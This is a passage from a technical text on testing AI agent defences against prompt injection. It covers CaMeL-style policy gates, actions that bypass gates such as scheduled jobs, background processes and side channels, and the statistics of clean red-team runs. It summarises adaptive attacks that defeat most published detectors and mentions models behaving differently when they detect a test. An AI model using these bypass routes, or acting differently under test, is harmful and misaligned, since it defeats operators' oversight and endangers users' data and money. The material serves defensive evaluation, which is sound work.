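A pack can test only a sample of the emails an attacker might write, but fixed rules let us reason about all of them, as with the payments gate that never reads the email. In general, if every action must pass the gate and the policy forbids a certain kind of action, every attack that needs that kind of action fails.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to prove that prohibitions always take precedence in VeriWeave. The gate denies a request if any matching rule prohibits it. Adding rules that allow the request or require review doesn't remove the prohibition, so the gate still denies the request. This holds for every possible request, including those outside the 60,000 test cases. They argue similarly that removing evidence can never turn a denial or a review into permission.

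A gate that asks a language model whether an action looks safe has no comparable proof, because nobody can list in advance what text will change the model's answer. The remaining doubts about the fixed gate concern the proof's premises. The program might not follow the written rule, an action might reach the bank by another route, or the policy might permit something harmful. Each premise can have its own probes, which gives them a much clearer purpose than "try to break the agent".

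CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, applies the argument to a complete agent. One language model reads the user's request and writes a program for the task. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads untrusted material, for instance to summarise an email. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before each tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this as separating trusted control flow from untrusted data. In the payments case, an email could supply an amount or an account number, but it couldn't add another payment to the program.

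According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, while an undefended agent solved 84%. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. No injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model.

The words "within its threat model" matter because two attacks did count as successes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains both. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment as a document directed, so the agent followed the document at the user's request. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's oracle wrongly counted the matching text as a successful attack. The payment case shows a real limit, since a rule about where instructions come from can't protect users who authorize a document to give them. Other designs that track the origin of data failed on the same cases, which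 suggests that the cause isn't specific to CaMeL.

CaMeL's designers also demonstrated side channels, which leak information through what a program does without copying it anywhere. For example, a program might send a reminder only if a confidential bank balance is below a certain amount. Whoever receives the reminder learns something about the balance, even if the reminder doesn't mention it. Narisetty and colleagues classify side channels as incomplete mediation, the failure that Anderson's second requirement was meant to rule out.

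### Testing whether the policy is right

*The LLMbda Calculus* also reports new runs of CaMeL by people other than its designers. With the policy checks off, attacks unexpectedly succeeded in two trials of a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The agent had written a loop that could carry out an instruction for each of its tools. The program was legitimate, but it gave the file's author control over what happened next. With the policy checks on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer of its ordinary tasks.

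The runs work as an ablation of the policy and show that separating the two models isn't enough by itself, at least for tasks this open-ended. A designer who had relied on the separation alone would have learned about the loop from a probe and could add it to the pack.

Attackers can also plant false data without any instructions, such as a wrong account number on an otherwise ordinary invoice. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested 108 such attacks in AgentDojo. The filter Llama Prompt Guard 2 detected none of them, but it detected 34.9% of 935 attacks that contained instructions. CaMeL with its normal policy checks let 23.1% of the data attacks succeed. None succeeded in its strict mode, which also tracks how untrusted data influences a program's choices.

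Both modes used the same architecture but differed in what they tracked and forbade. The testers had also extended CaMeL's policies to cover unsafe data in the agent's final answer, so the result partly reflects their policy writing. They warn that complete policies are much harder to define in real use than in a benchmark. *AutoDojo* (2026) likewise argues from CaMeL's structure that rewording an injection can't defeat it, provided its policies are correct.

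Strict defences can stop agents from completing ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* compared several defences on five models and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but on four of the models it also caused the largest loss of completed tasks. The comparison also needed control runs without any defence. In those runs, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, so every defence looked effective on that model.

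Policies that depend on the origin of data also rely on the first label being correct. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most designs treat whatever the user types as trusted. If a clerk pastes a supplier's note into the request, the note gets the clerk's label and the gate treats it as trusted. FIDES, another design of this kind, treats unlabelled data as trusted. Probes of this premise should attack the labelling rather than the gate, by pasting hostile text into a request, removing a label or passing the text through a second agent.

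### Testing whether every action reaches the gate

Even a perfect policy has no effect on an action that the gate never checks. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight arrangements of controls, including one with no controls. To measure how many actions each arrangement checks, they worked out whether it would check the action on each path.

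The simplest gateway, which sits between the agent and tools on other machines, was certain to check only one of the 15 paths. A control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could check 13. Five paths escaped every arrangement outside the kernel:

- A tool running inside the agent's own process opens a file or a network connection directly.
- The agent contacts a helper program on the same machine, which acts for it.
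- The agent gives a job to a scheduler, which runs it later.
- A background process keeps working after the tool call that started it has ended.
- A tool server sends a request back to the agent.

Each of these could matter to the payments company if its agent can run programs. A script that the agent schedules to run overnight could contact the bank when no tool call is in progress, so the gate in front of the payment tool would have nothing to check. A pack that attacked only this tool would still produce a clean result. Requiring the gate's key for every bank order would close the gap.

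Toyoda and colleagues then tested the arrangements with 15 fixed actions and no language model. A separate kernel sensor recorded what the agent's software did, and the researchers compared this record with the control's own log. Before each run, they sent an action that the policy had to deny, and they continued only if the control refused it and logged the refusal. Otherwise, a gateway that had started without its policy could have made the design look worse than it was.

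One arrangement combined a gateway with the permission checks built into the agent's software. It checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included file writes and direct network connections. ActPlane, a control in the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions and stopped one of them. It missed the eighth, a message sent over the network protocol UDP, and all the tool calls.

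A kernel control can in principle observe tool calls, and the researchers had assumed this in their analysis. ActPlane missed the calls because it had no hook, or point of interception, for them. The measurement revealed this gap, which the control's position on a diagram did not show. By these counts, ActPlane and the other arrangement together would have missed only the UDP message, although the eight arrangements don't include that combination.

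The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so the findings for the other 11 come from analysis alone. The researchers drew up the list of paths in discussions with two AI models, and it may be incomplete. In *guardscope*, "checked" means only that the action reached a control, which may still have made the wrong decision.

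## How much does a clean result prove?

The designers of the payments agent ran 120 probes and none succeeded, so the measured attack success rate is 0%. The true rate could still be above zero, since a system that fails against one attack in a thousand will usually withstand all 120.

The usual error bar is useless for a clean result. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the standard formula multiplies the observed success rate by the observed failure rate, divides by the number of cases and takes the square root. With no successes, the error bar is therefore zero, which would mean that 120 emails were enough to establish the true rate exactly. They recommend methods that give a sensible interval even when every case has the same outcome.

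### The rule of three

Suppose that every probe independently has the same probability *p* of succeeding. One probe then fails with probability 1 − p, and all *n* fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 120 probes produce no successes, the designers can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at most about 2.5%. This means that if the true rate were above 2.47%, more than 95% of 120-probe runs would contain at least one success.

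The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. This approximation is called the rule of three, and for n = 120 it gives 2.5%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were claiming zero deaths from keyhole operations. None of the published series they examined contained a major blood-vessel injury that cost a patient a limb or their life. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another. The approximation works well above about 30 trials. At 20 trials it gives 15%, compared with an exact bound of 14%.

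Published upper bounds for the same clean run can differ slightly. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate for agents that manage computer networks and counted no unsafe actions in 240 attacks. The paper reports an upper bound of 1.58%, while the rule of three gives 1.25%. The paper uses a two-sided Wilson interval, an approximation that allows for error at both ends. Either figure is fine if the report names the method.

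The bound also assumes that every attack the oracle records as a failure did fail. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to check how thoroughly researchers looked for events before reporting "zero events", as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. If the payments oracle catches only 80% of successful thefts, the 2.5% bound applies only to detected thefts, and the bound on all thefts is about 3.1%.

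### An upper bound is not an estimate

A bound of 2.5% is an upper limit on the share of attacks that get through, and the true share may be much lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three puts its risk at no more than 1.8%, but the old agent had a known risk of only 0.15%. They therefore start from a prior (a probability distribution for the risk before the new data) with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% limit falls to 0.11%.

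The payments designers have no old agent to compare with, so their prior would be mostly opinion. Choosing a "neutral" prior wouldn't solve the problem. Winkler and colleagues show that with ten clean trials, priors that statisticians commonly regard as neutral give 95% limits ranging from nearly zero to 24%. The rule of three at least doesn't depend on what the designers believed beforehand.

Using the bound as if it were the rate can also make a danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper limit as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder. The researchers' best estimate of that rate was lower, which raised the probability to 5.3%.

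### Variants that stand or fall together

The 2.5% bound assumes 120 independent trials, but the probes come in 12 families of ten variants. If the ten forged notes from the finance director differ only in the supplier's name, and the gate has no rule about that name, it will treat all ten alike. If every family behaves like this, the designers have in effect run 12 independent trials, and the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%.

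Most packs will fall somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, a formula from Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of variants per family, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between outcomes within a family. It is 0 if the variants are independent and 1 if they always agree. Dividing the number of probes by the design effect gives the effective number of trials. For the payments pack:

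| Correlation within families (ρ) | Design effect | Effective trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 120 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 63 | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 22 | 12.8% |
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 22.1% |

The middle rows are approximations. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that the design effect corrects a variance, so putting the effective number into the formula for a clean run is only a first-order approximation. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate differ between families, is more rigorous. Under both methods, clustering makes a lucky clean run more likely.

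We can't estimate ρ from a clean run. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a standard error that adjusts for clusters by measuring how scores within each cluster vary together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the adjusted error was three times the ordinary one. But when every score is zero, there is no variation to measure, so the adjusted error is also zero. Even when some attacks succeed, the adjustment is unreliable with few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for such corrections, and the payments pack has 12.

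The control run suggests how similar the variants within a family are. If the 90 probes that succeeded without the gate make up nine complete families, the variants probably agree closely; if seven or eight succeeded in every family, they are less alike. But this correlation is in the model's responses, and the correlation in the gate's decisions may differ. When the model responds to ten differently worded emails with the same payment request, a gate of fixed rules treats each request the same way, so its ρ within that family is close to 1.

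### Thousands of cases from a few templates

A designer can generate a thousand variants per family as easily as ten. The payments pack would then have 12,000 probes, and the rule of three would give a bound of 0.025%. With ρ at 0.5, though, the effective number of trials rises only from 22 to 24, and the bound falls from 12.8% to 11.7%. However many variants the designer adds, the effective number can't exceed the number of families divided by ρ. Doubling the families to 24 and keeping ten variants in each would lower the bound further, to 6.6%, with only 240 probes.

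Metere's clean run on enclawed used 800 attacks. If they had been independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be below 0.4%. But they came from templates, so the later attacks added little evidence beyond the first few.

The same question applies to the 240 attacks by Shayoni and colleagues, which were 80 scenarios, each run on three language models. If the three results for a scenario always agree, there are only 80 independent trials and the exact bound is 3.7%. Even 80 may be too many. The gate allows a high-impact change only if separate, trusted records show an approval for that tool, device and patch within a maintenance window. It doesn't rely on the ticket's wording, so another persuasive forgery in a ticket hardly tests it again. Without any defence, 82.5% of the 240 attacks led to an unsafe action, so the attacks could work. The contrast with that rate and the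 gate's structure are stronger evidence for the gate than the count of 240.

### Repeated runs

Running each of the 120 probes five times produces 600 runs but still tests only 120 attacks. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers as if they were separate questions, because answers to the same question are not independent.

Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested guards on 24 situations in which a normally cautious action becomes harmful. In one, waiting for a colleague's review lets ransomware finish encrypting a file server. Guards given only the proposed action caught none of the 24 traps, while a language model also given the current state of the system caught them all. Three runs with the model's randomness turned down gave identical results. This is good evidence that the outcome is repeatable, but repeating the same 24 situations doesn't add trials,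 so the upper bound on the rate of missed traps remains 11.7%. Counting the three runs as 72 trials would have lowered it to 4.1%. Choi and Kwon call the set a focused probe and limit their claim to scenarios of this kind.

Repeats serve a different purpose, finding attacks that work only sometimes. An attack that succeeds one time in five has an 80% chance of failing in a single run, a 33% chance of failing in all five of five runs and an 11% chance of failing in all ten of ten. In *The Instability of Safety (2025)*, one answer from the model Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 answers to the same prompt 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three answers matched it 95% of the time.

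Evaluators also need to state what they counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report in the card how many of those were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of risky prompts, but not the share of risky responses, which is closer to what users encounter.

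### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

A low upper bound on the attack success rate can be worthless as evidence that a gate works. *What Can Be Enforced? (2026)* ran AgentDojo's attacks against an agent built on a small open model. In the office workspace, none of 560 attacks succeeded, although the agent had no defence and completed many of its tasks. With a gate installed, the same result would have given an upper bound of about 0.5%, assuming the cases were independent, even though the gate would have made no difference.

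Kaur's way of handling this is to compare two hypotheses, that the system's risk is too high (a flawed design) and that it is acceptable (a sound one). The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the odds of a flaw before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. For a clean result it is

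[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n

where *n* is the number of independent trials, q1 is the probability that one trial finds a failure in a flawed design, and q0 is the probability that it finds one in a sound design. q0 is rarely zero. An acceptable design may have some small remaining weakness, and an oracle can raise a false alarm, as AgentDojo's did over CaMeL's quoted hotel reviews.

Suppose a campaign of attacks breaks 90% of flawed designs and 10% of sound ones. Kaur chose these values as an illustration and didn't measure them. If the campaign fails, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. A company that began with even odds would then put the odds of a flaw at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. A company that began at 9 to 1, perhaps because it knew how often first designs go wrong, would only reach even odds. Kaur expresses the ratio in bits. Each bit halves the odds, so a factor of nine is 3.17 bits.

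How much a failed campaign proves depends on the gap between q1, the share of flawed designs it would break, and q0, the share of sound designs it would break. If a campaign breaks 90% of flawed designs and also 90% of sound ones, its failure carries zero bits. If it breaks 90% and 85%, five independent failures together carry 2.92 bits, which is less than a single failure would carry if the campaign broke 90% of flawed designs and no sound ones. A reader therefore needs the attack success rate against sound systems as well as the rate against known bad ones. The 560 workspace attacks provide no evidence either, because they would have broken nothing with or without a gate.

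A pack can also distinguish some designs but not others. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) wrote several gates and tested them with a simulated model. Two of the gates checked the details of each tool call, one naively and the other with hardened rules. Single disguised injections succeeded about 15% of the time against either gate, so a test using only those attacks would not have distinguished the two. When an attacker could make up to 25 attempts and alter details such as recipient lists and file paths, 84.6% of campaigns succeeded against the naive gate and 30.8% against the hardened one.

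Aljumaily and colleagues also counted how many of 33 working variants each gate would let through. The naive gate let through 18, the hardened gate six, and a gate that tied permissions to the user's task, treated here as the sound design, only one. If a tester picks a variant at random from the full list each time, four picks without a success cut the odds that the gate is naive rather than task-bound by a factor of about 21. The same result only about halves the odds that it is hardened rather than task-bound, so a short clean test can be strong evidence against a crude fault but weak evidence against a subtle one.

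### Common failures and rare ones

Kaur uses q1 for the flawed system's failure rate on a fixed set of prompts. The probability that the flaw goes unnoticed in n independent trials is (1 − q1)^n. The table gives this probability for 12 and 120 trials, the lowest and highest counts for the payments pack, and for 520, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| True failure rate | 12 trials | 120 trials | 520 trials |
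|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 28.2% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 1 in 100 | 88.6% | 29.9% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98.8% | 88.7% | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 98.8% | 94.9% |

A system that fails on one prompt in a thousand has a better than even chance of passing a test of 520 prompts. The test would need 2,995 prompts to bring that chance below 5%. For a system that fails on one prompt in a hundred, 299 would be enough.

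Kaur gives the second finding as much weight as the first, and argues that people who dismiss safety benchmarks as worthless have overcorrected. If the payments designers' 120 probes are even roughly independent, a clean run is strong evidence against any fault that would let through one attack in ten. Many of the faults designers fear most during development, such as a rule that never loads, would let through far more.

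Distinguishing a mediocre system from a better one takes more data. Kaur often compares a failure rate with half that rate, since safety reports commonly claim a 50% improvement. A clean test needs 458 prompts to make a 1% failure rate ten times less likely relative to a 0.5% rate, and 915 prompts to make it a hundred times less likely. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the hundredfold change takes 9,204 prompts.

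Two theorems turn this into a general limit. Let N be the most independent trials a tester can afford, τ (tau) the likelihood ratio the tester wants to reach, and *r* the sound system's failure rate as a fraction of the flawed one's. The lowest failure rate that a clean result can address is then approximately

−ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

A clean test with a feasible number of trials can reach τ only if the failure rate is above this rate. With 100,000 trials and *r* at one half, a clean result cannot even halve the odds if the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and the result assumes independent trials and a fixed rule for judging success. A more sensitive oracle raises the observable failure rate, which may make a rare failure detectable in a feasible number of trials.

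Kaur claims that, at a 1% failure rate and 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single observed failure. Both results favour a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate, because a system should fail about five times in 520 prompts at 1% and about two or three times at 0.5%. The claim therefore does not mean that a clean run could outweigh a failure. A single failure still proves that the attack can work, which may well matter more to a payments company than which of the two rates is correct.

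### Measuring q1 with seeded faults

To estimate q1, testers need a system they know to be flawed. Kaur calls this a positive control and observes that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The designers of a gate can seed the faults themselves, for example by making 20 faulty copies of the payments gate. One copy skips the amount check, another accepts an account number with extra spaces, and a third leaves a second route to the bank open. The testers run the whole pack against each copy. If at least one probe succeeds against 18 of the 20, the estimate of q1 is 0.9.

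One trial here is a run of the whole pack against one design. The designers count their clean run as *n* = 1, not 120, because q1 already accounts for all 120 probes. They also need q0, which is harder to estimate because it requires a design known to be acceptable. If they only have an upper bound on q0, using that bound in the formula gives the cautious answer.

Seeded faults will usually overstate the pack's catch rate, because the designers can only plant faults they have thought of, and they wrote the probes with the same faults in mind. Suppose the pack catches 90% of seeded faults but only half of the faults that designers make without noticing. With q0 at 0.1, a clean run then gives 0.85 bits of evidence instead of 3.17, and lowers a 50% probability of a flaw to 36% instead of 10%. Twenty copies are also a small sample. If the pack catches 18 of them, the exact 95% interval for the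 catch rate is 68% to 99%, and that doesn't account for how the faults were chosen. Faults taken from past incidents or planted by an outsider would give a more believable figure.

Kaur warns that if a live model behaves differently when it detects a test, the rate measured on the reference system may overstate how well the test works on the real target.

### Why a campaign is one trial

Suppose the payments company hires an expert who sends the agent a hundred emails over a week, studying each reply before writing the next, and every attempt fails. Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial. Each email depended on the ones before it, so one wrong idea on Monday could have made all the later emails fail. Calculating a 3% upper bound on the attack success rate would require a hundred independent trials. A second trial would need a different operator, or a new random seed for an automated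 attacker, with nothing carried over from the first.

With one trial, the rule's exact formula gives an upper bound of 95% on how often such campaigns succeed, which is practically no limit. The failed campaign can still be strong evidence that the design is sound. If this expert would break 90% of flawed designs and 10% of sound ones, failure is nine times as likely with a sound design as with a flawed one, which amounts to 3.17 bits of evidence. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to provide as much evidence when comparing failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. Three independent failed campaigns of that quality would divide the odds of a flaw by 729. However, it is hard to know that the expert is that good, and experts who learned from the same papers may all miss the same attack.

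### Which attacks the bound covers

All of these bounds concern the population from which the testers drew their probes. Miller assumes that the questions in a test are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen collection of possible questions. That is often reasonable for arithmetic problems, but the payments designers wrote whichever 120 emails occurred to them instead of drawing them from such a collection.

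If a program generates 300 attacks at random and none succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1%, at 95% confidence, on the success rate of that program's attacks. That limit doesn't apply to attacks the program can't generate. AgentDojo's bank, by contrast, is a fixed list of 144 cases. A tester who runs them all against a gate with fixed rules and scripted proposals has checked the entire list, so there is no sampling error, and the result gives no statistical information about a 145th case.

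Kaur gives an extreme example in which a system fails on only one kind of input, which almost never appears in the test but makes up nearly all of what the system later receives. Even a large test can come out clean, although the system then fails almost every time in use. To apply a bound to other attacks, the designers need a reason to think that those attacks resemble the probes, however many probes they ran.

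## What happens when attackers adapt to the defence?

An attacker who wants the company's money has no reason to send emails that resemble the designers' 120 probes. If one email fails, the attacker can send another, and an attacker who knows how the defence works can choose the attack it handles worst. Most probe packs consist of static attacks, which are written before the defence exists or without regard to it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the attack based on how the particular defence works or responds.

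Security engineers judge a defence by the strongest attacker who knows its design. The principle goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. Designs rarely stay secret, because products come with documentation, employees leave and attackers can experiment. Averaging results over weak and strong attackers would also mislead a company, because one strong attacker is enough to empty its account.

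Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) add in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the attacker in a test should have ample computing power. Otherwise the defence may do well only because the attacker had too little. Cryptographers accept systems that could be broken with enough computation, but only if the amount needed is beyond any existing technology. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day does not meet that standard.

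Defences for image classifiers had already failed in this way. *AutoDojo* recounts that many were reported to be highly robust to fixed attacks, but in 2018 Athalye and colleagues broke them by adapting the attacks. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, which their designers had already tested against adaptive attacks.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, studied 12 published defences for language models. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and two were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model.

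Some of the defences add instructions to the prompt, and some train the model on examples of attacks. Others put a separate detector in front of the model, or run a check that is meant to be hidden from the attacker. None checks proposed actions against a fixed policy, so the results provide little evidence about gates that do.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker and chose for each defence the ones they thought most likely to work:

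- A search program could query the defended agent up to 800 times per scenario. One language model proposed new attempts after seeing how earlier ones had gone, and another scored them. Against detectors, the program also received the detector's confidence score.
- An attacker model learned by reinforcement, which means that training rewarded it for attempts that scored well. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each case and could read the methods section of the paper that described the defence.
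- A gradient-based attack used the model's internal calculations to improve its text. The researchers tried it only on one of the jailbreak defences.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them whether a defence was in place.

The attack success rate exceeded 90% for most of the 12 defences. The table compares the search program's results on AgentDojo cases with those of the benchmark's own fixed attack.

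| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
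| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so its failure against the defended model is no evidence that any of the defences work. The adaptive attack is a much better test of them because it succeeds 75% of the time on the undefended model.

In the first row, Spotlighting made almost no difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro, lowering the success rate of adaptive attacks from 100% to 99%. PIGuard lowered it to 71%, but the agent then completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence.

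Nasr and colleagues write that static attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences, while their search succeeded more than 95% of the time. That contrast depends heavily on the model. The 1% is for Spotlighting on a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither defence looked strong even against the static attack. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded only 47% and 69% of the time against the two defences. The researchers believe a larger budget would bring high success rates there too, but they didn't test this.

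Several defences slowed attacks without preventing them. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. On GPT-5 Mini, it rose from 58 to 110 with MELON. These medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they understate the average effort required of the attacker. Such defences may still deter attackers who give up early. Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors as one useful but limited layer.

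MELON also gives a rare measurement of how much knowing the design helps an attacker. The defence runs the agent twice under different conditions and compares the tool calls. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker had the paper and the code, so keeping the design secret would have stopped about a fifth of the attacks.

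An adaptive attacker can also learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one experiment, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning raised its score without exploiting a real weakness in the defence, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. This is less likely with a static pack, because nobody has tuned its attacks to the scoring.

### Attackers with smaller budgets

*AutoDojo* tests a much weaker, and arguably more realistic, attacker than one who runs 800 queries with access to a detector's confidence scores. This attacker sees only how often its planted text succeeds, and doesn't know which defence the agent has or what the user will ask. A commercial language model revises the text for six rounds per attack goal.

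The benchmark covers ten defences and five models. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Defence | Type | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
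| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits actions | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | Limits actions | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | Limits actions | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Limits actions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard and CaMeL both had perfect scores against static attacks, but their scores differed under the adaptive attack. The effect was much smaller on other models, where the adaptive attack's success rate against PIGuard was 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Static and adaptive attacks rarely fooled Haiku even without a defence.

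Some adaptive rates in the table are lower than the static ones because the benchmark had to produce new text and couldn't reuse an existing attack that already worked. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better, so the higher of the two rates is the fairer estimate of what this attacker could achieve.

The attack also succeeded more often when the user's instructions were open-ended. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% of cases where the user had told the agent to do whatever a document required. With such open-ended instructions, an attacker's text can look like ordinary task material, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands finds none. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 24 open-ended cases, built from four user tasks.

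Two other studies from the same period also suggest that defences do worse when attackers adapt, though their numbers need careful interpretation. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences on two small open models with six adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate of the strongest attack on each defence rose from 21.7% for static attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done best under static attack, including PIGuard and MELON.

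The static rates come from 420 cases, but the adaptive rates come from 40 cases that the researchers had selected as vulnerable, because running every adaptive attack on every case would have taken too many resources. Part of the increase may therefore come from the choice of cases. The study still shows that these defences can fail, but we can't use it to measure how much adaptation raised the success rate.

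In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li gave an attacking language model up to 15 rounds in each of 21 scenarios. The attacker saw the defender's earlier replies, but the defender treated each message as a new conversation. Attacks succeeded in 0–1% of cases when only the first message counted, and in 8.3–19.0% when all 15 rounds counted.

Some of that increase would have happened without any adaptation. If each message had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 independent messages would succeed 14% of the time. To separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of repeated attempts, a tester would need another control run in which the attacker sends 15 prepared messages and ignores the replies.

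Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against the two most resistant models in that benchmark, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% for GPT-5.4, but the models were weak in different scenarios. In one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. Those two rates each come from about 15 runs, and the 95% interval for the 60% rate is wide, from 36% to 80%, but it doesn't overlap with the interval for GPT-5.4. An attacker who can choose the scenario will care about the 60% rate, which isn't visible in the overall average.

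### Why a gate may be harder to beat than a detector

An attacker needs a text that the detector lets through and that still gets the model to carry out the attacker's request. The attacker can phrase the same request in countless ways, and each failure can help them choose the next wording. Retraining the detector on the successful attacks doesn't stop further attempts, because *AutoDojo* can run its search again on the new version.

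Rewording an attack doesn't help against a gate with fixed rules, such as the one in front of the payments agent. The attacker has to find a harmful action that the policy permits or corrupt something the gate relies on.

The *AutoDojo* results fit this explanation. The adaptive attack hardly changed the attack success rates for Progent, ROPE and CaMeL, which check each tool call against rules. It more than doubled the rate for DRIFT, which also uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, a judgement the attacker can try to influence. DRIFT's rate was still low, at 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini and 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

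Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an attack written specifically for it. Progent uses a fixed check that allows a tool call only if the rules permit it, but a language model writes those rules from the user's request and can widen them while the agent works. The attack targeted this model, because if it got the model to permit a harmful call, the check would let the call through.

The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's rules. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, paired each with every attacker goal, and ran the whole study three times.

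| Setting | No defence | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

No attack succeeded in the office workspace even without Progent, so it adds no information. Excluding the workspace, the averages are 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%. Progent prevented most of the attacks that otherwise worked. But it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

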